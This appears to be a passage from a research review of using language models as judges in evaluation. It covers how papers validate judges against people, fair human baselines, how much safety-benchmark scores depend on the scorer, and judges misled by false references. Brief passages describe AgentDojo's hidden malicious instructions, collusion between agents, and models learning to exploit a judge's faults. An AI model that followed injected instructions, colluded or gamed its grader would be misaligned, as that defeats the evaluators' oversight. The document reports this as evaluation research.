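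A paper counts as having checked its judge against people even if it did so in only one language, which may be English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a graded dataset already existed. English is also the language in which a model judge is least likely to grade poorly.

Three of the eight papers without any check judged text in low-resource languages. One used only GPT-4o to grade Nepali text and cited earlier work on the model's language coverage instead of comparing its grades with people's. Another covered 18 languages and treated the judge's preferences as the correct labels. The review also describes evidence that judges do worse in low-resource languages. Fu and Liu tested how consistently judges graded across 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3,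 with the lowest consistency in low-resource languages. Another paper found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia.

The three sets of papers give very different rates:

| Papers counted | What counts as a check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 679 text-generation papers with a judge | An explicit comparison of the judge's grades with human ones | 37% |
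| 49 healthcare studies with a judge | Any human evaluators | 73% |
| 33 multilingual papers with a judge | A comparison with human or other trusted labels in at least one language | 70% |

The higher figures are no evidence that healthcare or multilingual researchers are twice as careful, because both rest on easier tests.

### What the comparisons find

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest comparisons, in *LLMs instead of human judges?* They gathered 20 datasets of language tasks that people had already graded, named the collection JUDGE-BENCH, and asked 11 language models to reproduce the human grades. Agreement with the human grades varied widely between datasets and between models. It depended on the property being graded, the expertise of the human graders, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A model that does well on one dataset may do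 badly on another, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people before using it as an evaluator.

Yang and colleagues similarly found that agreement between judges and people varied with the quality being judged. They used 70 papers that people had coded by hand, because their automatic extraction missed most of the results that papers report in tables. It recovered about four comparisons per paper, while human readers found about fourteen. Judges had fairly high median correlations with people on overall quality, but the medians for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with wide variation between studies. Agreement was also poor on whether a text was useful for its task.

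A judge may correlate poorly with people on fluency and still be able to recognise bad prose. Most text from current models is fluent, so the scores may vary too little to produce a high correlation. Suppose a person and a judge each rate ten summaries, and each gives eight of them a 5 and two a 4, but they give the 4s to different summaries. Their scores match on six summaries and differ by one point on the other four, yet the correlation is −0.25. Both graders would probably notice a garbled paragraph. But a claim that a new model writes slightly more fluently than the last one depends on these small differences, and a low correlation is a good reason to doubt it.

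The existing checks also tend to cover overall quality and correctness. A paper can report good agreement on overall quality and then use the same judge to score coherence, where agreement is usually worse.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and collected the results of those that reported one of three common statistics. Percent agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. The 96% came from a group of four models grading multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The lower correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical text graded on several qualities at once.

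These figures probably overstate how well judges agree with people, because a team whose judge did badly would often change the prompt or the model before publishing. The figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, and fewer once studies that appear under two statistics are counted only once. Other studies may have checked their judges with other statistics.

Small changes in the test can also change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. In another study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is lenient because any verdict on a pass-or-fail question matches at least one expert when the experts disagree.

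### The same judges on three benchmarks

Reviews collect results from different judges on different tasks, so it is hard to separate a judge's skill from the difficulty of the task. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer).

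On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa's correction for chance. That explanation fits the RewardBench results. When two verdicts are equally common, kappa falls below agreement by exactly the share of items on which the graders disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the RewardBench labels on 5.7% of pairs, and its kappa was 6.4 points below its agreement.

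On MT-Bench, chance explains much less of the gap, which probably comes mostly from the different treatment of ties. Subtracting 33 to 41 points is therefore not a valid correction for agreement rates in general.

Judges that score about the same on MT-Bench can score very differently on JudgeBench, where guessing would give about 50%. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 have 84.1% and 84.8% agreement on MT-Bench, but 66.4% and 95.6% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, have 83.2% and 83.6% on MT-Bench, but 66.7% and 81.2% on JudgeBench. A team that validated its judge only on MT-Bench could have picked any of the four and reported nearly the same figure. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

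They also ran judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench. But its verdict changed on 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. A judge can make the same mistake every time, so a consistency test can't replace a comparison with people or trusted labels.

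The newest of these judges dates from March 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that had it. Current models that reason before giving a verdict would probably do better on JudgeBench, where many items need mathematics or code. They may have less room to improve on MT-Bench, because people disagree about which answer they prefer.

### Human grades as a standard

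Chehbouni and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, dispute the assumption behind every comparison with people that the human grades deserve to be the standard. They argue that researchers adopted model judges before examining whether they are valid and reliable, and they question whether a judge can stand in for human judgement. Human evaluation of generated text has long-standing problems, including inconsistent procedures and criteria that papers define differently or not at all. If two graders mean different things by "coherence", a judge that agrees with one of them has not necessarily measured coherence.

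Mei and colleagues, who audited how papers report human evaluation, argue that poor documentation makes this worse. Six of the 49 healthcare studies reviewed by Li, Akhtar and colleagues didn't report their evaluators' qualifications. In the others, evaluators ranged from graduate students to board-certified specialists with decades of experience.

Because people disagree with one another, some papers use the agreement between people as the standard for the judge. If two doctors agree on 70% of answers, a judge should not be expected to agree with either of them on 95%. In HealthBench, agreement between the model judge and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 on macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to both verdicts, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, a panel of model judges scored 0.47 with clinicians on a measure of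 how closely ratings match, while clinicians scored 0.43 with one another.

By this measure, the judges did about as well as a doctor. That supports using them where researchers would otherwise have hired one doctor to grade, but it doesn't show that the grades are accurate. Agreement between clinicians was 0.43, which means they often gave the same answer quite different ratings, and the ratings of a judge that matches them are just as uncertain. If the disagreement reflects real differences of clinical opinion, a single score from either a doctor or a judge hides them.

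Scoring a judge by its agreement with people also penalizes it when it is right and they are wrong. For example, a judge that detects a mistake most doctors overlook will get a lower score. Comparison with people can show that a judge is about as close to human opinion as another person would be, but to show that it is more accurate than people, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a verified answer.

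### A fair human baseline

Researchers often measure how well the judge agrees with the median of several people's ratings, then compare this figure with how well people agree with one another. This unfairly favours the judge, because the median smooths out individual quirks that remain in the ratings each person is compared with.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much this matters. They reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six, and 124 pieces of Java code with nine. For a fairer baseline, they measured how well each person agreed with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders and treats small disagreements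 as less serious than large ones.

The table shows some of the results for the best judge from each original study.

| What the graders rated | Judge and the human median | People with one another | One person and the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a commit message explains why the code changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| How well it describes what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| How readable the code is | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
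| How fully a summary covers Java code | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In the first and third rows, the judge no longer seems to do better than people when the fairer baseline is used. The judge did worse than the left-out person in all nine combinations of task, language and quality, although the difference for readability was small enough to be due to chance.

For 91 of the code summaries, all three people gave different scores for how fully the summary covered the code. On these, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while human agreement was close to zero even against the fairer baseline. These figures alone don't show that the model can settle questions on which people disagree.

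He and colleagues tested that conclusion by treating one of the three human ratings as the judge's and scoring it on the summaries where the other two disagreed. This human "judge" also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

The lead arises because the researchers chose summaries on which raters disagreed. Suppose two people rate a summary 1 and 5. Their ratings are four points apart, and the median is 3. Almost any other rater, whether a person or a model, will give a score closer to 3 than the two scores are to each other, and needs no special insight to do so.

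Raters disagreed about how well half of the 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On these disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63. People's agreement with one another was 0.40, but when one person was left out of the median, that person's agreement with it was 0.57. There were enough raters for one group to pick the disputed messages and another to grade them, and this nearly eliminated the difference between GPT-4 and the left-out person. GPT-4 was about as good as a person on these messages, but there is no evidence that it was better.

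Selecting only the items on which everyone agrees has the opposite effect. People agree perfectly on these items by definition, so any judge will look worse. When the researchers left one person out and had the remaining raters determine which commit messages were unanimous, that person's agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 on what had changed and to 0.76 on why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both. A judge's disagreement is hardest to justify on unanimous items, and a single figure for the whole dataset would mix them with the disputed ones. He and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately and leaving the disputed items to people.

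Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original studies' best judges in at most four of the nine comparisons. On why a commit had changed the code, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below the older GPT-4's 0.75. The test somewhat favored the older models, because the researchers reused prompts that the original studies had found to work best with older models, and those studies had chosen their best judges using the same human ratings. Qualities such as conciseness and readability are also partly matters of taste, so there is no obvious reason for a more capable model to agree more closely with a particular group of raters. The results therefore don't rule out large gains on questions with a correct answer, like those Norman and colleagues found between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench.

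## Which claims rest on a model's grade

A judge that can't tell readable code from unreadable code would ruin a paper about readability, but would do no harm to a paper that counts how many programs pass their tests. How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the authors conclude from its grades. Most papers use judged scores for one or more of five kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the judge must know | What else could grade it | What no longer follows if the judge errs |
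|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is correct | Whether it means the same as the reference answer, or how to solve the problem if there is none | Exact matching, tests if the answer is code, an expert | That the model solved this share of the problems |
| Open-ended work is good | What the intended readers value, and whether the facts are right | Readers or experts | That one model writes better than another |
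| The reasoning is sound | Whether each step follows from the ones before | A proof checker if the argument is in a formal language, an expert | That the model reached its answers by valid steps |
| An agent completed a task | What the agent changed, as well as what it reported | A check of the files, accounts or database afterwards | That the agent can do this kind of work |
| A model behaves safely | Where discussing a harm turns into helping with it | Experts, an answer key for multiple-choice questions, a check for forbidden actions | That the model is safer than another, or safe enough to release |

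### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Reasoning is the most common subject in Bean and colleagues' review, accounting for 18.5% of the 445 benchmarks, or about 82, ahead of alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%). Most of these 82 benchmarks do not rely solely on a model's grade. Only about 14 benchmarks in the whole review did, so even if all 14 tested reasoning, about 68 reasoning benchmarks would still have another primary metric. That metric is usually exact matching, because researchers often test reasoning with problems whose answer is a number, a letter or a short phrase.

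If a model's score on a benchmark graded by exact matching rises from 60% to 90%, the gain doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But the score covers only the final answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that researchers often treat a good result on mathematics problems as proof of general mathematical reasoning ability. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4. Exact matching accepts this correct answer, although the method would fail on almost any other fraction.

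Models often reach the right answer despite faulty steps. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. In some, the model used a remembered fact that happened to agree with the text. In others, it made a mistake and then corrected it, which is much less worrying.

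*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an even higher rate. For three models with seven or eight billion parameters, between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. "Flawed" means a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so a different cut-off would change these percentages. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

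A person or a program had to grade the steps to produce these figures. A paper can use exact matching instead of a judge only if its claims are about answers. To claim that the reasoning is sound, a paper needs an expert, a proof checker or a judge that can follow the argument, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

A well-designed experiment can sometimes replace that judge. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. Someone had to read the solutions to find these jumps, but the paper could test the models' memory just by comparing answers. It had models give only a final answer, with no working, and checked whether the right one was among their most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the written solution had made such a jump. The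 paper concludes that models had probably memorised many of these answers in training, though some may have been easy to guess.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version with a value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. Every reply had to include a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve", so counting rejections takes little judgement. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. A benchmark with only the valid problems would not have revealed this weakness, however accurate its scoring.

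When Yang and Wang retested four models, they let the models mark a problem as "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly for three models, but three also solved fewer of the valid problems. Both changes can be counted with a rule, but judging whether an explanation identifies the real defect requires a grader who understands mechanics.

### Open-ended work and agents' tasks

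Claims about the quality of open-ended work are the hardest to support without a model as grader, because human grading is expensive and word-overlap metrics are unreliable. A claim that one model writes better than another can still hold if the grader's errors affect both equally, but not if the grader overrates a style that only one of them has.

Agents are often easier to grade than models that only write text, because their actions have effects that can be checked. If someone asks an agent to cancel a meeting, a script can check whether the meeting is still on the calendar. A judge that reads only the agent's final message can't verify that the agent cancelled it.

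Most safety benchmarks for AI agents use rule-based scoring. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Their table lists 28 with rule-based scoring, seven with a model as judge, four with both and one with human-written rubrics. They call judges "the dominant paradigm" in the text, but their table lists four times as many benchmarks that use only rules as ones that use only a judge.

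One of the 28 is AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the emails and other data an agent reads, then checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent followed them. AgentHarm, the benchmark with human-written rubrics, also uses a language model for some of its grading, so 12 of the 40 use one for at least part of their grading.

This kind of check needs a definite event to look for. Collusion between agents may leave no single forbidden action in the record, and Li and colleagues cite a study that found that a judge was not enough to detect it. They also describe ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulates the tools an agent uses. Human reviewers checked the failures ToolEmu identified and confirmed 68.8% as real risks. ToolEmu's unadjusted failure rate would therefore be too high, unless ToolEmu also missed a similar number of real failures.

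### How much a safety score depends on the judge

When a chat model answers a harmful request in its own words, there is no reference answer to compare it with and usually no change in the world to check. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much safety scores depend on the grader. They chose five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies, and split each into its prompts and its scorer, which consists of the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold for "unsafe". Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers.

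On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

| Scorer taken from | Judge model | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It answers the question to some degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
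| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for violating a policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The scorers differ mainly in what they count as unsafe. If a model explains in general terms how data breaches expose private information, some scorers penalise the explanation, while others count it as safe because it gives no usable steps. Three of the five scorers use GPT-4o-mini, yet their results range from 29% to 45%, so changing the instructions and scale can move the result by 16 percentage points with the same judge model. A more capable judge would not remove that difference. The study has no human grades, so it cannot show which scorer is closest to an expert's judgement.

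Changing the scorer also affected results more than changing the prompts. For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the unsafe rate varied when they swapped one component and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they swapped scorers and 0.099 when they swapped prompts. They call this result suggestive because it comes from five benchmarks and only eight of the 13 models showed the pattern.

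Claims about very safe or very unsafe models are more reliable than claims about those in between. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination of prompts and scorer that Khan and Hadfield-Menell used for ranking, and two models that developers had altered to rarely refuse stayed among the four least safe. But one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. Agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

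The format of the question can change a safety score too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. A rule extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, and a judge graded the open-ended ones.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that don't just agree with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
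| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Models thus seem safer when they answer in their own words. They may behave differently when they aren't shown the sycophantic option, or the judge may be more lenient than the rule. Gringras points out that the experiment can't separate these explanations, because the grader changed along with the format. A language model audited 30 of the open-ended answers on bias and found no lenient grades, but a human regrading would be a stronger check. Whatever the cause, the format affects which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, at 57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75% to 60% on the open-ended questions.

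Another check in the same paper suggests that safety verdicts are harder to reproduce when they come from a judge model. Gringras had GPT-5.2 regrade 50 answers from each of four benchmarks. Agreement with the original grades (kappa) was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA, where a rule had graded the multiple-choice answers. It was only 0.49 on the one benchmark that a judge model had originally graded, a set of prompts that test whether a model refuses the right requests.

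*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the judge's influence across many more benchmarks. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tended to rank models alike if both used a judge or neither did. Once the study accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject ranked models no more alike than benchmarks on different subjects. Judges may be introducing a common preference into everything they grade, but benchmarks that need a judge also ask for longer, freer answers, and some models may be better at those.

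A safety score may not measure safety even when answers are graded against a key. BBQ includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' ranking by BBQ accuracy is closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

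### Judges and fixed rules in one paper

Many papers use both model judges and rules, and you can't always tell from a benchmark's name which one graded it. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scorer for every benchmark it uses. The paper proposes an extra stage of training, between initial training and later tuning, on texts containing reasoning about a user's intent and the consequences of an answer. It reports that this stage makes small Qwen models comply with far fewer harmful requests and improves their general ability, and that these benefits last through later training.

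| What Zhao and colleagues tested | Benchmarks | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and six others | Judge decides whether the model complied or refused |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH-500 | Judge compares the response with a reference answer |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Judge receives lists of correct and incorrect answers |
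| Following instructions | AlpacaEval | Judge picks the better of two responses |
| Knowledge and common sense | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag | Rule reads the chosen option |
| Varied reasoning tasks | BIG-Bench Hard | Rule looks for the reference answer in the response |

GPT-4.1-mini is the judge throughout. Its task on GSM8K is fairly simple: find the final number and compare it with the reference. Judges make mistakes even at this. On AlpacaEval, it is instructed to prefer the answer that is more helpful, correct, complete and relevant, so we can't tell from a win which of the four qualities decided it.

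Other papers score some of the same benchmarks differently. Bean and colleagues describe GSM8K as an exact-match benchmark. Gringras's main experiment used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, but the comparison of formats used a judge for the open-ended version of MMLU. So two papers can both report "accuracy on TruthfulQA" even though only one figure depends on a model's grade.

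Zhao and colleagues checked their safety judge, GPT-4.1-mini, by having three stronger models regrade a sample of 500 responses. On average, the three agreed with it on 98.1% of the responses. But all four models used the same instructions, and the comparison of scorers showed that instructions can matter a great deal. The check shows that other models apply these instructions in nearly the same way. It doesn't show whether people would sort responses into help and refusal the same way.

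### The removal test

To find out which of a paper's conclusions depend on a judge, readers can list the main conclusions, cross out every result that came from a judge, and recalculate any average that mixed judged scores with others. The conclusions left without evidence are the ones that depend on the judge.

Zhao and colleagues draw conclusions about both general ability and safety. Their main measure of general ability is an average over seven benchmarks, two of which, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, use the judge. It leaves out GSM8K and MATH-500 because the training data came partly from the same sources. Removing the two judged benchmarks leaves five scored by rules:

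| Model | Average of seven, before and after the training | Average of the five without a judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.8 → 58.6 | 38.4 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 → 73.1 | 55.1 → 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 → 77.1 | 72.1 → 79.1 |

The gain shrinks by five or six points for the two smaller models and hardly changes for the largest, so the conclusion that general scores improved still holds.

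A judge model scored all nine safety benchmarks, so the conclusions about safety depend entirely on its scores. Without them, no result shows that the models became safer or that the effect lasted through later training. The claim that the method eases the trade-off between safety and ability would also be unsupported, because it requires evidence about both.

These conclusions may still be true. The smallest model's measured compliance with harmful requests fell from 30.4% to 8.4%. For the judge's errors to explain the whole fall, it would have to miss nearly three quarters of the harmful answers it would have caught before the training. The training teaches models to discuss consequences and suggest alternatives, and a judge might misclassify such answers as refusals even when they include harmful details. This could account for part of the fall, but probably not most of it. Having people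 grade some responses from before and after the training would be more informative than checking again whether models agree with each other.

The scores that pass the test also need scrutiny. Before the training, the smallest model scored 81.7% on BIG-Bench Hard but only 33.0% on MMLU and 38.7% on ARC-Challenge. The rule for BIG-Bench Hard accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so a response that mentions several options can pass without choosing the right one. The same model scored 23.7% on HellaSwag, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. It may have chosen correctly more often than that, but in a form the rule could not recognize. Part of the gain in general ability may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

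The test covers only the scores that serve as evidence. Zhao and colleagues also used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, to filter the training texts and to provide rewards in some experiments. A bad filter might produce a worse model, but it wouldn't make that model's MMLU score wrong. Using the same judge to train and grade a model is more of a problem, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's faults and score higher as a result.

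A paper that fails the test may still have been right to use a judge instead of a rule. A simple way to grade safety without a judge is to search for typical refusal phrases, but this can misclassify a response that apologises and then helps, or one that declines in unusual words. Gringras compared such a search with the judge on five exploratory findings, and the search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

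One of the same study's conclusions about safety passes the test. Besides comparing question formats, Gringras tested six models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise calls to a model. A map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and merges the results. This type lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points over four benchmarks. The losses came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, where answers were scored by a rule, while scores rose on the one benchmark that used a judge. Removing the judged scores would therefore make the average loss larger. The finding about question formats fails the test because a judge graded the open-ended half of every comparison.

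## Judges that compare an answer with a reference

The narrowest task evaluators give a model judge is to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference answer, as Zhao and colleagues' judge does on GSM8K. The judge doesn't need to solve the problem, and some evaluators instruct it not to in the prompt. It can still get the comparison wrong, and the reference can be wrong too.

### A fixed rule first, then a judge

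Comparing text character by character takes little computation, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested this on 141 general-knowledge answers that people had labelled right or wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference text, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

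In mathematics, a rule-based matcher can use algebra software to recognise that x(x + 1) and x² + x are equal. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict matcher of this kind with a small language model judge on 400 responses. The matcher accepted no wrong answers, which puts its false acceptances below 0.75% with 95% confidence. It erred by rejecting right answers, while the judge tended to accept wrong ones.

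Many evaluators therefore run the rule first and send only the answers it rejects to a judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to search questions this way. If an answer exactly matches one on the accepted list, grading stops. If not, GPT-5.6 Luna decides whether it means the same as an accepted answer. The model is instructed, for example, to accept "USA" for "United States".

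In this design the judge can only raise the score. The rule has already removed many right answers from the pool the judge sees, so even a low false acceptance rate can add several points. *Beyond Scalars* plays down this risk because its rule decides most cases and people agreed with the judge on more than 95% of a sample of 100. But the rule doesn't always accept most of the right answers.

In *StudyBench* (2026), a small model made 24 attempts at each of 280 problems. The rule accepted 739 of the 6,720 answers, and the judge accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 that the rule had rejected. This raised the score from 11.0% to 37.1%, so 70% of the accepted answers depended on the judge. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw, about 220 of the accepted answers would be wrong, which is more than three points of the score. *StudyBench* also reports that the rule finds 30% of the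 right answers, but this figure assumes that the judge is always correct.

*An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a similar weakness, because a larger model decided which answers counted as right. A judge reviewed the answers that exact matching had rejected. According to the larger model's labels, more than 90% of the answers the judge accepted were right, and the judge accepted more than 90% of the right answers.

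### A strict judge of legal answers

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with people in *Beyond Case Law*. They collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety rules from a government petition website, along with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, accepted an answer if it was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official one. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's own answers while consulting the official answers and relevant laws. The two raters agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

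| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, yet the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1% and the people put it at 72.0%. The accuracy figures differ because the judge rejected twelve right answers for every wrong one it accepted. The table implies that the judge's sensitivity is 85%, its specificity is 97%, and its kappa with the people is about 0.74. Readers can't tell from the agreement rate or kappa alone that the judge's score was ten points too low.

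A judge this strict also makes the gap between models look smaller, because a better model gives more right answers that the judge can mark wrong. If the judge made errors at the same rates on a model that was right 20% of the time, it would score that model at about 20%, and a true gap of 52 points would appear as about 43.

Chae and colleagues traced most of the wrongful rejections to short official answers. The judge treated the official text as complete and penalised answers that gave more specific detail. It also rejected some correct answers that were less detailed than the official one, perhaps partly because it was instructed to check for comprehensiveness. People could reasonably disagree about when an incomplete answer is wrong, so some of the ten points may reflect a different standard rather than mistakes by the judge.

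Other graders err in the opposite direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of error rates, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. In another test, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each task, whether a judge is more likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

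### References that contradict the judge's knowledge

A reference can be false or out of date, and the judge may have learned a different answer in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing the reference for each of about 3,450 questions from four datasets with a false one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. Others were plausible mistakes, such as Iceland being made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

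GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. Thirteen judges graded both sentences against both references. The researchers treated the supplied reference as the standard, so a judge was correct to accept "Bing Russell" when that was the reference.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 98.5% of the time with true references and 49.8% with random false ones. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible false references lowered accuracy less, by 22 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Llama.

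Lee and colleagues conclude that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they know, and that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Their own results for GPT-5 are an exception, since it never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. "Disregard" is also too simple a description of what the other judges did, as the results for SciQ with random false references show:

| Judge | Accepts the true answer, which contradicts the reference | Accepts the false answer, which matches the reference |
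|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with reasoning | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |

A judge that relied only on the reference would accept every answer that matched the reference but contradicted the judge's own knowledge, and reject every answer that matched only its knowledge. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would do the reverse. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of each kind, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The small Qwen model accepted most answers that agreed with either. Only GPT-5 consistently followed the reference.

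The judge's knowledge seems to cause the conflict. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the loss almost disappeared. Losses were also small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. On SciQ with random references, telling it to rely solely on the reference cut the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason before answering raised the loss to 66.2. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, GPT-4o often judged the reference wrong and then rejected the answer that matched it.

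Real benchmarks rarely contain references as absurd as Bing Russell, so the losses from plausible mistakes are a better guide to ordinary use. If a benchmark's reference is that Iceland is made of glaciers, a judge that rejects "glaciers" violates its instructions but keeps a factual error from affecting the score.

### Judges that follow a false solution

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found the opposite problem. Three people marked each of GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the same answers without a reference solution, with a correct one, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five judges, made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example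 by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

| What the judges received | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Rank correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% | 0.849 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.885 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.772 |

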